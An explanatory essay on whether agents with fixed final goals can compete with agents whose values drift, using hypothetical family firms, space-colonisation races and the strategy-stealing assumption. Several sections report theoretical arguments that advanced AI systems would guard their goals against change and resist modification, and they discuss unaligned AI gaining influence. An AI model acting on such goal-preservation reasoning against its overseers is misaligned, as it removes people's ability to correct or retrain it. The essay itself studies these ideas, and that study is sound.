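# Can an agent with fixed goals adapt as well as one whose values drift?

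## What does it mean for goals to stay fixed while an agent adapts?

Philosophers and economists use "agent" to mean anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, including people, firms, governments and some computer programs. When the world changes and an agent's old methods stop working, it can change how it pursues its goals. The goals themselves may also change, sometimes without anyone intending it. Agents whose goals change might seem to adapt better, since they have one more thing that can adjust. The standard reply is that an agent can change everything about how it acts while keeping the same goals, so changing the goals adds nothing.

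### Final goals, instrumental goals and drift

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it believes this will serve a final goal, and the agent drops the instrumental goal when that belief changes.

A hypothetical saddler named Marsh founds a firm in 1890 to give his descendants a secure living, and he wants nothing else from it. When cars replace horses, his daughter switches to making car seats. Her sons buy sewing machines and lay off the hand stitchers. Their children close the workshop and import office chairs. By then nobody in the firm can make a saddle, and the family has thrown away things that earlier generations spent decades building, such as its reputation among horse owners. The founder would not have objected, because he wanted the reputation only to sell saddles, and he wanted to sell saddles only to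 support his family.

The Marshes can change their strategies, heuristics (rules of thumb) and instrumental goals while keeping the same final goals. We can call this ability instrumental flexibility. In *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, Bostrom (2012) treats such change as routine, since any intelligent agent will revise its subgoals as it learns. But an agent normally has a reason to protect its final goals from alteration, because it is more likely to get what it wants now if it still wants it later.

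A saddler named Pell founds a firm for the same reason as Marsh, and for sixty years an outsider could hardly tell the two firms apart. The Pells also move into car seats. Their managers want the firm to grow because a big firm gets the large contracts that support the family. Over time, the managers come to want growth for its own sake. The managers of the 1970s would want it even if it ruined the Pells, and it eventually does, when they mortgage the family's houses to build another factory.

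The Pells underwent value drift, a change in final goals that the earlier goals did not call for. Such drift can happen within one agent's life or between an agent and its successors, such as successive generations of managers at a firm. The entry *Value drift* on LessWrong, an online forum, uses the term more loosely for any change in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, and counts a person's changing beliefs among the examples. The narrower sense is more useful here because an agent with fixed goals can also change its beliefs about what works. A fixed-goal agent is an agent or a line of successors whose final goals stay the same. A drifting agent is one whose final goals change and who does not guard them.

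A final goal is one that an agent wants for its own sake, and it need not be good. In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1996) separates the contrast between ends and means from the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness, which people often run together. Only the contrast between ends and means matters here. The later Pell managers want growth for its own sake, so growth is their final goal whether or not it has any worth in itself.

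Drift is also easy to confuse with finding out what one wanted all along. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those goals are and want their beliefs about them to improve. If a Marsh grandson reads the founder's letters and discovers that "my descendants" always included an adopted son's children, the firm will start to support more people without changing its purpose.

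Some real changes of final goals are not drift either. In an endorsed goal change, an agent changes its final goals because its present goals recommend the change. Bostrom lists four situations that can produce one:

- Other agents can see what an agent wants and treat it accordingly. A firm that honours its promises for their own sake may get deals that a merely calculating firm cannot.
- Others have preferences about the agent's goals, and the agent has a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
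- The agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming a person whom compassion moves.
- Part of the agent's goals costs more to store or process than it is ever likely to be worth, so the agent discards it.

His most familiar example is someone who decides to have a child. They may not care much for children, but they can still predict that they will come to value this child for its own sake. Perhaps they want to be the sort of person who cares about someone in that way, or they want the life of a parent and accept the shift as part of it. Either way, they endorse the change based on their current goals. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik makes the same exception when he defines goal preservation as preventing drift, except perhaps where an agent's current goals support a change. If an agent benefits from a change it endorsed, that doesn't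 count in favour of drift, because an agent that guards its goals could have made the same change and refused all the others.

### Chance, selection and learning

Biologists and researchers who study culture use "drift" in a more specific sense, and people arguing about values tend to switch between the senses. Three processes can change what a lineage of agents wants.

One cause of drift is chance. Young songbirds learn their songs from other birds, and *Mechanisms of Cultural Evolution in the Songs of Wild Bird Populations* uses "cultural drift" only for random processes in what a population keeps and loses. Such drift favours no particular result, so its outcome is not adaptive. As sources of randomness in human culture, Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024), in *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, mention fallible memory, learners' misunderstandings, and accidents of sampling in small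 groups, which can make even harmful variants common. A family firm is a very small group, so if the one Pell who understood the founder's purpose dies young, his successor may have only a half-understood version of it.

Selection works differently. Richerson and colleagues give the example of Polynesian explorers who made long, dangerous voyages in search of uninhabited islands. Crews with better boats or better navigation plausibly survived more often to pass on their designs. The designs improve over time even if no boatbuilder works out why one hull is better than another. Values can spread in the same way. If a slump closes most of the firms in a county, and the survivors are those whose managers love growth, then growth becomes the normal purpose of a firm even though no manager has changed their mind.

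Learning is the third process. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) describe a version that Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled in the 1980s as "guided variation". People improve a practice by trial and error or by reasoning, then pass on the improved form, without anyone choosing among rival forms. If everyone changes the practice in the same direction, the population soon converges on the result. Individuals produce the change themselves, so guided variation works even when everyone starts out alike, whereas selection needs differences and slows as they disappear. Acerbi and Mesoudi count one mixed case as selection, in which people survey the practices around them and adopt the one they judge best, because this only makes an existing practice more common.

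These processes lend very unequal support to the idea that drifting agents adapt better. Chance alone lends none, since a random change of purpose has no tendency to suit the circumstances. Learning by trial and error requires a standard for judging results. When the Marshes try a sewing machine and keep it because it brings in more money for the family, the founder's purpose supplies that standard, so the learning is just instrumental flexibility. For learning to change a final goal without that goal's endorsement, the standard has to come from something else, such as habit, praise in the trade press, or the pleasure of a full order book. It would take a further argument to show that goals formed this way make an agent more successful. Selection is the strongest candidate because it does fit values to circumstances, but it does so across a population rather than within a single agent.

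### One agent or many

"Drifting agents adapt" may mean that each agent does better, or that the group does better because some members fail and others spread. The Polynesian boats improved in the second sense, since the crews of the worse boats drowned.

Suppose a hundred firms of equal size let their purposes drift. Ninety close and the other ten grow to ten times their original size, so the combined size of the hundred is unchanged. A founder deciding in advance whether to let his firm drift would therefore expect no gain on average, and the most likely outcome would be closure. Someone who saw only the ten survivors would find large firms whose purposes suit the times well, and might conclude that drift helps firms grow. A fair comparison between fixed-goal and drifting agents has to count the failures. With other numbers, the drifting firms might come out ahead on average, and then the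 question is whether a fixed-goal firm could have made the same moves without changing its purpose.

The balance of power among values in a society can also shift while every agent's goals stay the same. Tomasik distinguishes this from drift in individual goals. He was answering AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument that owners of capital might keep a steady share of influence in a world of machine labour. Tomasik replies that some investors put their money into Google and others into Pets.com, so their actual shares change even if each investor's expected share stays constant. The investors' goals need not change for this to happen. Tomasik finds it more troubling that the competing values might mutate through evolutionary pressure, mistakes when agents improve themselves, or random change. If today's values are gone in a thousand years, the values with more power now will not have more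 power then.

### Why competition makes this matter

In this debate, agents compete for influence, meaning resources and power that can serve many different ends. Cash, land and credit are useful to both the Marshes and the Pells, while a warehouse of saddles is worth little to anyone who does not want saddles. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, basic resources such as space, matter and energy could serve almost any goal. Agents with nothing else in common would therefore want the same resources, so we can ask which of them will end up with more.

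If what an agent wants affects how much influence it gains, competition will in time change which values have power. *On Evolved Values*, by the economist Hanson (2021), argues that evolution selects for creatures that do whatever leaves more descendants in the long run. He predicts that, with enough further selection, our descendants, both artificial and biological, will know directly and abstractly that they value having more descendants. Institutions would not prevent this. Where mobs punish anyone who breaks their norms, selection favours those who please the mob, and under a strong world government it favours those who win influence over that government. People may instead use their resources for what they now value, but Hanson writes that they must then accept that "tendencies like yours will become a declining fraction of future behavior". The only way he sees to avoid this is to stop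 evolution or slow it drastically, which would need a strong government over the whole civilisation and would risk slow decay.

This is an argument for one particular goal, not for drift. A line of agents that had always wanted descendants, and guarded that goal carefully, would do very well in Hanson's world. Drift may help lines that start with other goals, because it may lead them to the goals that competition rewards, which they would never reach by guarding the ones they have. So if success depends on final goals, agents that start with the wrong ones and keep them will lose influence, whether or not anyone thinks the winning goals are worth having.

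That last point worries the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Competition rewards power, not goodness, so every chance to trade some goodness for power might make an agent more likely to win. In a public talk, *Can Goodness Compete?* (Carlsmith, 2025), he lists leisure, beauty, consciousness and concern for the weak among the things that intense enough competition might erode. But he also notes that winning approaches can emerge either through natural variation followed by selection or through agents' deliberate strategy. An agent that can plan can therefore look for a winning approach without waiting for its values to change at random.

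Much of the dispute over whether competition will keep shaping values starts from the claim that some values compete better than others. Agents who value hard work and rivalry may gain more resources than agents who live for pleasure. In the county of the saddlers, the Pells put all their money into new factories while the Marshes pay their cousins a comfortable dividend. After thirty years, the Pells own most of the trade.

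The reply is that a far-sighted agent with enough self-control will foresee that indulging its values now would leave it weaker later. It can adopt the strategy that the more competitive agent would have used, then use what it gains to pursue its own values. The Marshes cut the dividend, match the Pells factory for factory, and look after the cousins once the competition is over. This copying is called strategy-stealing in the literature. On this view, the Marshes could have had any advantage the Pells got from their love of growth by deciding to pursue growth themselves.

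The counterargument is that copying works this smoothly only if an agent can keep its own values and those of its successors stable without using resources to do so, whereas an agent that does not care what its successors want never needs to use resources this way.

The question from here on is whether the middle reply is right, leaving aside what it takes to guard a goal. The reply is a bold claim about ability, because it implies that whatever the Pells do to gain influence out of a love of growth, the Marshes can do just as well for the sake of the cousins.

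## How does the argument for changing only the strategy work?

To keep up with the Pells, the Marshes need a reason to hold on to the founder's purpose while everything else in the firm changes, and they need to be able to do whatever the Pells do. Writers on artificial agents worked out the reason first.

### The reason to keep a goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Omohundro argues that advanced AI systems of almost any design would try to improve themselves and protect their goals from change, unless their designers took steps to counteract these tendencies. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk, he derives both tendencies from the fact that an agent's changes to itself affect everything it does afterwards. If a chess-playing robot finds a faster algorithm, it will play better in every later game, but if it accidentally changes its goal,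 it will pursue the wrong thing from then on. It therefore has a strong reason to look for better algorithms and an equally strong reason to check that none of them alters its goal.

Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later piece on his website, has a milder example. Someone offers to change the chess robot so that it also wants to play checkers. Checkers is harmless, but the robot would resist because it judges the change by its current goal, and the change would make it play less chess.

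Bostrom makes the same argument and suggests that keeping one's goals may matter even more than staying alive. Software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and download skills, making it hard to say which of them was the same individual as before. He thinks it might then make more sense to follow a goal from one agent to the next than a body or personality. The Marsh firm is a modest example, since it has its founder's purpose and almost nothing else of his.

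Omohundro also gives a reason to think a planning agent could adapt better than evolution does. Markets and natural selection put pressure only on weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting. An agent that examines itself can also look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. The Marshes can notice that a single carmaker buys most of their seats and find other customers before the carmaker leaves.

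With a few exceptions, then, a capable agent will try to keep its final goals. Omohundro and Bostrom explain why it would do so, but how much this would hurt it in competition is a separate question. For example, the founder of a firm may have an excellent reason to keep it to its purpose and still see competitors ruin it.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, gave a reason to expect large losses. He modelled colonists who spread between stars by launching "seeds", which try to found colonies that launch more seeds. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it. Hanson assumed that the colonists' values vary or can mutate, and that each colony is free to act on its own. After long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain, because slower ones fall behind. This holds almost regardless of what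 the first colonists wanted. Most of what they launch is lost, since on average only one seed from each colony at the frontier survives to found another. Even colonists who have fallen behind should hurry to catch up, so the wave may leave large amounts of resources unused.

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term future, answered this view with a story about two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Locusts don't have to win, because the Eudaimonians can put off the building that would slow them down. They can travel at nearly full speed until they get to the most distant galaxies they can ever reach, and only then start turning resources into happy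 lives.

Until then, the only difference between the two fleets is that the Eudaimonian probes carry some extra instructions. Any self-replicating probe needs an AI system, star maps and a vast technical library, which might fill many exabytes (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to create good lives later, or just to obey orders sent after the probe, might add one part in a billion to this data. The data storage is a small part of the probe's mass, next to the fuel, engines and manufacturing equipment. Shulman therefore suggests that the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts have travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, and chance differences in the spacing of stars or in meteorite impacts would matter far more.

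The Eudaimonians' lag stays tiny because the expansion of the universe limits how far either civilisation can travel. More distant galaxies recede faster, so only those within a few billion light-years are reachable. Without that limit, even so small a handicap would eventually decide the race. If the civilisations started ten light-years apart, the lag would equal that initial distance after ten trillion light-years of travel. After a trillion trillion light-years, it would be a trillion light-years, and the Locusts would long since have surrounded the Eudaimonians and taken nearly everything beyond them.

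The Locusts may also gain speed by being wasteful, since they might dismantle whole solar systems to fuel rockets that have a minute chance of reaching the frontier. Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do this too at first, wherever it increased the total resources they could eventually use for good lives. As unclaimed stars ran out, the waste would gain them less, so they would cut back, and they would have no reason to burn the last systems they settled.

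This argument assumes that the Eudaimonians' goal doesn't change during the journey. Shulman points out that computers can compare several copies of the same data and correct errors, which makes mutations far rarer than in animals. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi makes a similar case about future AI systems that could do almost all human work. Unlike the owners of a family firm, these systems need not die and leave decisions to successors who disagree with them, and if their goals did drift, it might be possible to reset them to an earlier state.

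The Eudaimonians must also be able to hold what they settle. If every star system needed all its resources for defence, none would ever be left for anything else. Shulman accepts that the need for defence could interfere with very slow projects, but he expects that a civilisation could at least use its resources quickly.

In a comment, Hanson largely accepted the argument. He agreed that a civilisation with a large share of the initial frontier could end up with a large share of the resources that nobody burned. It would first have to compete as aggressively as the others, and use a star for its own purposes only when that star was too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that it may be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

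Hanson also pointed readers to his chapter *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), which models how some of our descendants might live in a million years. He sees at least a 5 percent chance that its assumptions apply well to at least 5 percent of them, which indicates how speculative this kind of modelling is. The Eudaimonians show that a fixed goal need not slow an agent down much, but not that real agents could manage the necessary patience. For example, a Marsh who spends thirty years matching the Pells factory for factory must still remember afterwards that the factories were for the cousins.

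### Strategy-stealing

The Eudaimonians copy only one strategy, going fast. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers the same idea for strategies in general. He is concerned with "unaligned" AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want. The assumption is that for any strategy such a system could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of "flexible" influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use.

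The name comes from game theory. In a two-player game where both sides have the same moves with the same results, and an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win. If she did, the first player could make any opening move and then use her strategy himself, so both would be certain to win, which is impossible. The proof works even if nobody knows what the strategy is. It doesn't work for chess, where a player may be in a position that any move would make worse. It also doesn't work for Go when White gets extra points for moving second, because the scoring is no longer the same for both sides.

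This proof covers two-player games with turns, and competition for influence isn't one, so Christiano starts instead from an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. If the humans split into 99 equal groups, and each gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans would keep 99% of the total. Taylor's theorems apply only under restrictive conditions, though. One covers a very specific type of game, and another assumes that a coalition knows the other players' strategies in advance.

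The idea is most plausible for money, because an agent can make the same investments as a rival and keep the returns. It is less plausible when success depends on who else shares an agent's values. If a rival gains by working with like-minded people, an agent can copy this only if people who share its own values are at least as common. A majority can therefore copy a minority, but the reverse isn't always possible. Some strategies also exploit rules that happen to favour one side, such as obscure procedures in a parliament. To copy these, the other side would have to change the parliament.

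Christiano concedes that there is no clean argument for the assumption. He calls it a plausible default and lists eleven ways it could fail. He says it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while studying the possible failures. Other researchers have accepted most of his list and concluded that the assumption is simply false in the setting he has in mind.

Christiano thinks the most important failure historically has been value drift between generations. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the distant future had no good way to act on them, however rich he was. Christiano doesn't worry much about this kind of drift. He is inclined to give way to later generations as earlier ones gave way to his, and he thinks they may well be wiser. He also expects machines to make most decisions before long, which would make the handover between generations optional.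 Only the point about machines bears on whether fixed goals can compete, because wiser successors may make drift less regrettable without giving the noble's own goals any more influence.

Another failure on the list arises because people want things besides long-run influence. Suppose the AI with 1% of resources spends all of them on shaping the future, while the humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI then accounts for 1/10.9, or about 9%, of the total spent on shaping the future. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that the majority might partly offset, for example by taxing savers. Carlsmith's similar list of exceptions includes moral rules against lying and stealing.

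*Why might the future be good* (2013), an earlier essay by Christiano, goes further and argues that natural selection should not favor any values over others at all among agents that expand because they understand that expansion is useful. An agent that wants a universe full of happy people and one that wants a universe full of copies of itself both have reason to gather resources first.

Christiano admits that history doesn't look like this and offers two explanations. The first is that animals mostly act on short-range drives rather than reasoning back from distant aims, so evolution produced creatures whose drives lead them to multiply. The second is that humans can only pass on their values through very imperfect copies. Organisations have the same problem, since a foundation that wants to last has to hire new staff, who gradually pull its values towards those of the people available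 to hire. Christiano also observes that organisations that value expansion for its own sake expand aggressively, whereas others find it hard to expand as a means to something else without compromising their values. The Pells and the Marshes differ in this way, and the difference favours the Pells.

Christiano hopes that future organisations or machines will plan well enough to escape this pattern. In the discussion below the essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the stable-valued planners people can build in time may be too inefficient to survive among other designs. The historical record can't settle this because it contains few agents that could both plan over centuries and keep their goals. We can infer from it that such agents are hard to produce, but little about how they would fare.

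### The argument in general form

We can state the argument without reference to spaceships or AI. Call a policy a complete rule for what to do in response to anything the agent might observe. Let I(p) be the influence that an agent can expect to have at the end of the competition if it follows policy p. Let D be the set of policies that a drifting agent might follow, and F the set open to a fixed-goal agent. If every policy in D is also in F, then:

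max I(p) over F ≥ max I(p) over D

The fixed-goal agent can gain at least as much influence as the drifting agent can, for the same reason that adding names to a list of runners can't make the fastest time on the list slower.

The less obvious step is to treat drift as part of a policy. The Pells' values change several times, but an outsider could describe everything they do as a rule about what to do and when: move into car seats when saddle sales fall, build another factory when a large contract comes up, and so on. The Marshes could follow the same rule without changing their values, and they could also leave out mortgaging the houses.

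Random drift doesn't alter this. Suppose the Pells' new values are equally likely to lead them to triple the size of the firm or to halve it. Their expected size is the average of 3 and 0.5, or 1.75 times the present size. If the Marshes can tell which policy is better, they can choose it and expect 3 times the present size. If they can't tell, they can toss a coin and expect 1.75, the same as the Pells. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so randomness alone gives the Pells no advantage. If unpredictability helps, the Marshes can deliberately randomize their strategy.

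The inequality shows what a fixed-goal agent can do, but the agent may not choose to do it. The Marsh founder wanted a secure living for his descendants, so the firm should pursue growth only as far as this serves them. If he had cared only about his own comfort over the next ten years, he could have matched the Pells but would have had no reason to. *Why might the future be good* makes the related argument that selection favours patience. Patient investors earn more and eventually own more, and the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who care now about what happens then. Competition therefore favours long-term goals over short-term ones, even if it is neutral among long-term goals.

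Even an agent without perfect patience may find it worthwhile to keep expanding. Bostrom considers one that discounts future resources at a constant rate. Distant gains are worth almost nothing to it today, but so are the resources it would spend in the distant future to pursue them.

### Five conditions

The inequality itself is trivial. Whether it applies to a real agent depends on five conditions:

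1. The agent's goal permits the strategy.
2. The agent can find the strategy in time.
3. The agent can change its strategy and its goal separately.
4. The goal keeps its meaning as the agent learns.
5. Others do not treat the agent differently because of its goal.

If a goal rules out the winning policy, that policy is in D but not in F. Assadi describes how farming displaced hunting and gathering. Farmers got more food from the same land, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. A band that mainly wanted many surviving descendants could copy the farmers, but one that wanted above all to keep living by hunting could not, because farming would have destroyed the way of life it was trying to protect.

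The inequality compares the best available policies, but a real agent can choose only among those it has found, so it may miss a strategy it would be willing to use. Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion of Christiano's assumption, noting that people may fail to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they don't understand it. An agent may also find the strategy too late. Bostrom points out that competitors may have secured everything within reach before a late starter begins to colonise.

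The argument assumes that an agent can change its strategy without changing its goals, which the distinction between ends and means doesn't guarantee. Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. If so, an agent doesn't need a particular goal to plan well. But he doesn't claim that every combination would be easy to build, and he notes that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

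Christiano thinks the most important way his assumption could fail involves AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to want what people intend. If every sufficiently smart AI system inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who loved paperclips and useless for everyone else. People may face a milder version of this problem, because a Marsh who acts like a Pell for thirty years may become one.

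The goal must also still make sense when the agent's beliefs change. Suppose the founder had wanted his firm to please a particular god, and his grandchildren stopped believing in that god. They could still build factories, but it would be unclear what building them for the founder's purpose meant. There would then be no well-defined fixed-goal agent to compare with the Pells.

Finally, writing influence as I(p) assumes that it depends only on what an agent does, not on why. If a bank can tell which managers love growth for its own sake, and lends only to them, the Marshes will get less from the same moves. Threats can also break this assumption. Christiano imagines that 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The minority may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half, and the majority can't copy that threat. Several of Bostrom's exceptions to goal preservation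 also arise because others respond to what an agent wants.

If a condition fails, the inequality no longer rules out an advantage for drifting agents, but that doesn't show they have one. To show that drift helps, one would have to find a strategy that works better for the drifting agent, and then show that drift leads to it often enough to make up for the times it leads to worse ones.

### How close a match has to be

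Christiano's assumption promises "similar" influence, and whether similar is enough depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose two agents start out equal and both grow exponentially, but one has a growth rate that is higher by d. After a time t, it will be e^(dt) times as large as the other. A gap of 0.1% per generation has these effects:

| Generations | Size of the faster agent relative to the slower | Slower agent's share of the total |
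|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 times | 48% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 times | 27% |
| 10,000 | 22,000 times | 0.005% |

The gap is barely noticeable after a hundred generations, but after ten thousand the slower agent has practically disappeared. To stay within 5% of its rival's size for that long, it would have to keep the gap below about five parts in a million per generation. If the competition never ends, any constant gap will eventually put it outside that 5%.

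A single loss, by contrast, doesn't compound. If the Marshes pay out a tenth of their firm's value once and then grow as fast as the Pells, their firm will always be a tenth smaller than it could have been. If regular dividends reduce its growth by one percentage point a year, it will be about three-quarters the size of the Pells' firm after thirty years and about a third after a century. So the Marshes can afford an occasional large expense for the sake of the cousins more easily than a small permanent one.

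A drifting agent benefits from compounding only if its advantage lasts. But the Pells don't protect their love of growth, just as they didn't protect the founder's purpose, so a later generation may come to prefer racehorses. Selection could keep the love of growth common among firms, but it would not preserve it in the Pells.

Space colonisation differs from business here because it isn't exponential in the long run. Bostrom notes that a sphere of colonies would add new volume at a rate roughly proportional to the square of the time since launch, so its total volume would grow with the cube of that time. If two civilisations expanded in separate regions and one was slower by a part in a trillion, its volume would be smaller by about three parts in a trillion, however long they kept expanding. The Eudaimonians are in danger only because the Locusts could eventually get in front of them and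 cut them off. They escape because the reachable universe runs out before that happens. A firm in a market with no such limit would have to match its rivals far more exactly.

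## Which goals leave an agent free to use any strategy?

An agent with fixed goals can copy a rival's strategy only if its goals allow that strategy. Some goals allow almost any strategy, while others rule out the one that is winning.

### One firm with four possible purposes

Suppose a large carmaker starts buying seats from the saddlers' county. It gives each contract to the firm that promises the earliest delivery, and it rarely punishes lateness. The Pells promise dates they know they will miss and put all their profits into new workshops. Their firm is worth 100 at the start and grows by 6% a year. If they quoted honest dates, they would lose enough contracts to slow their growth to 5%. Paying the family a comfortable dividend would reduce growth by three percentage points.

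The Marshes start out the same size and face the same carmaker. What they can do about it depends on what their founder wanted:

| What the founder wanted | What the firm can copy | Value after 30 years | What copying everything would cost by his standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest possible fund for his descendants in a hundred years | Everything | 574 | Nothing |
| A comfortable income every year for each living descendant | The lies, but not the saving | 243 | Thirty years of income |
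| A large fund, built without telling a lie | The saving, but not the lies | 432 | More than any gain could repay |
| A county where people can take each other's word | Everything, if the gain is worth the damage | 432 or 574 | The trust that the lies destroy |

If the founder wanted the largest possible fund in a hundred years, and didn't care how the Marshes made the money or whether anyone enjoyed it before then, they can match the Pells exactly. Goals about the total amount of something in the far future generally leave an agent free to use any strategy, because it can put off everything it wants until the competition is over.

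The goal of giving living descendants a yearly income is different because the firm can't make up for a missed year. A cousin who is eighty now will get nothing from a dividend in thirty years. The Marshes still have some room to adapt. If the firm were about to close, they could stop the dividend for five years to save the firm, because later cousins would get nothing if it closed.

The founder who forbade lying left his family free to build workshops, work nights and study the carmaker's habits. They could also keep a stock of half-finished seats so that they could promise early delivery dates and meet them. This might win back much of the missing percentage point. If it didn't, they still wouldn't lie, even if lying became ten times as profitable.

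A founder who wanted people in the county to trust each other would also dislike lying, but would weigh it against other things. Perhaps the firm could use its extra profits from lying to set up a court that makes every firm keep its promises. He would want his family to lie if the court would create more trust than the lies destroyed, but not if people who have been cheated never trust anyone again. Unlike the family with the absolute rule, his family could therefore change its policy on lying when the facts changed.

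### Patience and taste

Economists have studied a simpler version of this question, in which traders differ in how much they enjoy consumption, how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, model a market where people can bet on, or insure against, every possible event. They find that the traders' tastes don't affect who survives in the long run, as long as each trader becomes desperate enough when close to having nothing. What matters is a survival index:

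s = log β − I

Here β is the weight a trader gives to next year relative to this year, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities. I is zero if the beliefs are exactly right. If anyone else in the market has a higher index, the trader's consumption eventually falls to zero.

In the simplest case, each trader saves a fraction β of their wealth every year, and saving more can make up for a fairly large mistake in beliefs. Suppose one trader saves 95% and knows that a coin is fair, while another saves 98% and thinks it lands heads 60% of the time. Their indices are about −0.051 and −0.041, so the second trader ends up with practically all the wealth.

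This is good evidence that many different goals can be equally competitive, but Blume and Easley (2006) show in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that tastes can affect survival when traders can't insure against everything. The model also leaves out scruples. Its traders differ in what they enjoy, but they can't gain by lying, so refusing to lie never puts them at a disadvantage. The model therefore implies that a yearly dividend is dangerous for the Marshes, but it doesn't cover their founder's rule.

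Patience may also have a drawback that the model leaves out. Christiano argues that selection favours people who care about the distant future. Crawford (2024) replies in *Should we expect the future to be good?* that such people have more reason to hesitate before doing anything drastic, because they take the size of possible harms more seriously and know how poorly they can predict them. They may also doubt that their present values are the ones they would hold after more thought. Someone who cares only about the next few years can still change the next century by accident, for example by reshaping an institution for their own convenience.

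This is a weaker objection to patience than it may seem. A patient agent has a reason to hurry if it would lose more influence by hesitating than its caution is worth. But it might correctly decide against a risky move and then lose to a rival that makes the move and gets lucky.

Christiano treated weak concern for the future as a one-time disadvantage. Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai replied that people might decide, on reflection, that they should have cared much more about the long term. If so, they could lose much of what they would have wanted even from a one-time disadvantage.

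### Races that somebody wants to run

In his 2025 talk, Carlsmith distinguishes two ways competition can destroy things people value. In an arms race, both countries may build weapons only because the other does, when both would prefer to spend the money on something else. Both would be better off if they could make and enforce an agreement. He accepts that this is hard in practice, but nobody wants the race to continue.

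The harder cases are those in which one side's goals give it an advantage. Carlsmith's main example is an agent that values expansion for its own sake, like Shulman's Locusts. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. An agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would hate this waste and gladly sign a treaty against it. The expanding agent wouldn't sign, because it wants to burn through resources.

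Similarly, suppose both families in the saddlers' county run night shifts that exhaust everyone and win neither family extra contracts. If the Pells only want to support their family, the two firms can agree to close at six. If the Pells love the sight of a workshop running all night, the Marshes have much less to offer them in return for closing.

Carlsmith lists several other values and habits that could give a rival an edge:

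- **Moral constraints.** A rival may be willing to lie, cheat or steal when an agent is not.
- **Harm done by the strategy.** The most competitive political system might depend on exploitation or tyranny, which some agents would hate to cause. People sometimes answer that free societies have done well so far, but Carlsmith thinks that a hundred years of history tells us little about all the systems that might be possible.
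- **Special vulnerabilities.** An agent that cares about fragile things, such as human bodies, has to protect them. A rival without such attachments can use those resources for something else.
- **Less reflection.** A rival may never ask whether its methods cause suffering, and so never slow down, even if it would be horrified by the answer.

A less reflective rival may have the same final goals. Two firms could both want to avoid harming their workers, and the one that never checks for injuries might grow faster. It would be making a mistake by its own standard, but its competitors would still lose contracts to it.

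Crawford also expects people with fanatical values to break moral constraints and seize power more readily, and uses a simple model to show what such a persistent advantage could do. In the model, a group's share of the population rises when it spreads faster than average. Careful altruists start with 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start with 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists' share rises to just over 20%, then falls as the fanatics take over.

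The rates are only assumptions, and Crawford doubts that any fanatical group would keep such a lead for long. In another run of the model, ten fanatical groups take turns spreading faster than the altruists. Each has a rate of 2 for one step and 0.8 for the other nine. The altruists keep a steady rate of 1.5 and end up outnumbering them. So if ruthlessness only helps in an occasional crisis, an agent may not need to copy it.

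A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that most of these handicaps could just as easily affect agents with bad values. Carlsmith agreed that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose a different rival to illustrate each handicap. A real rival might have scruples or vulnerabilities of its own. He also doubts that competitors have a single ranking, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land. We can usually imagine a goal that would compete better than a given one, but that doesn't mean any agent has it.

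Carlsmith does see a reason to expect such rivals to appear. An agent that starts to value power for its own sake may gain a small advantage, so selection could gradually push agents in that direction. But a particular firm might not drift that way. The Marshes, for example, might lose their ambition before their objection to lying if they stopped guarding their purpose.

### How much does a scruple cost?

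A firm that refuses to lie can still compete by cutting its prices. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, use this to argue that stronger competition need not make firms behave worse. Suppose that exaggerating how long a seat will last lets a firm charge £10 more for it. The Marshes would give up £15 a seat to avoid lying, so they tell the truth and charge £10 less, and customers find their seats just as attractive. If twenty more firms enter the market, everyone's prices fall, but the Marshes stay honest because lying would still bring in only £10 more a seat, less than the £15 they would give up to avoid it.

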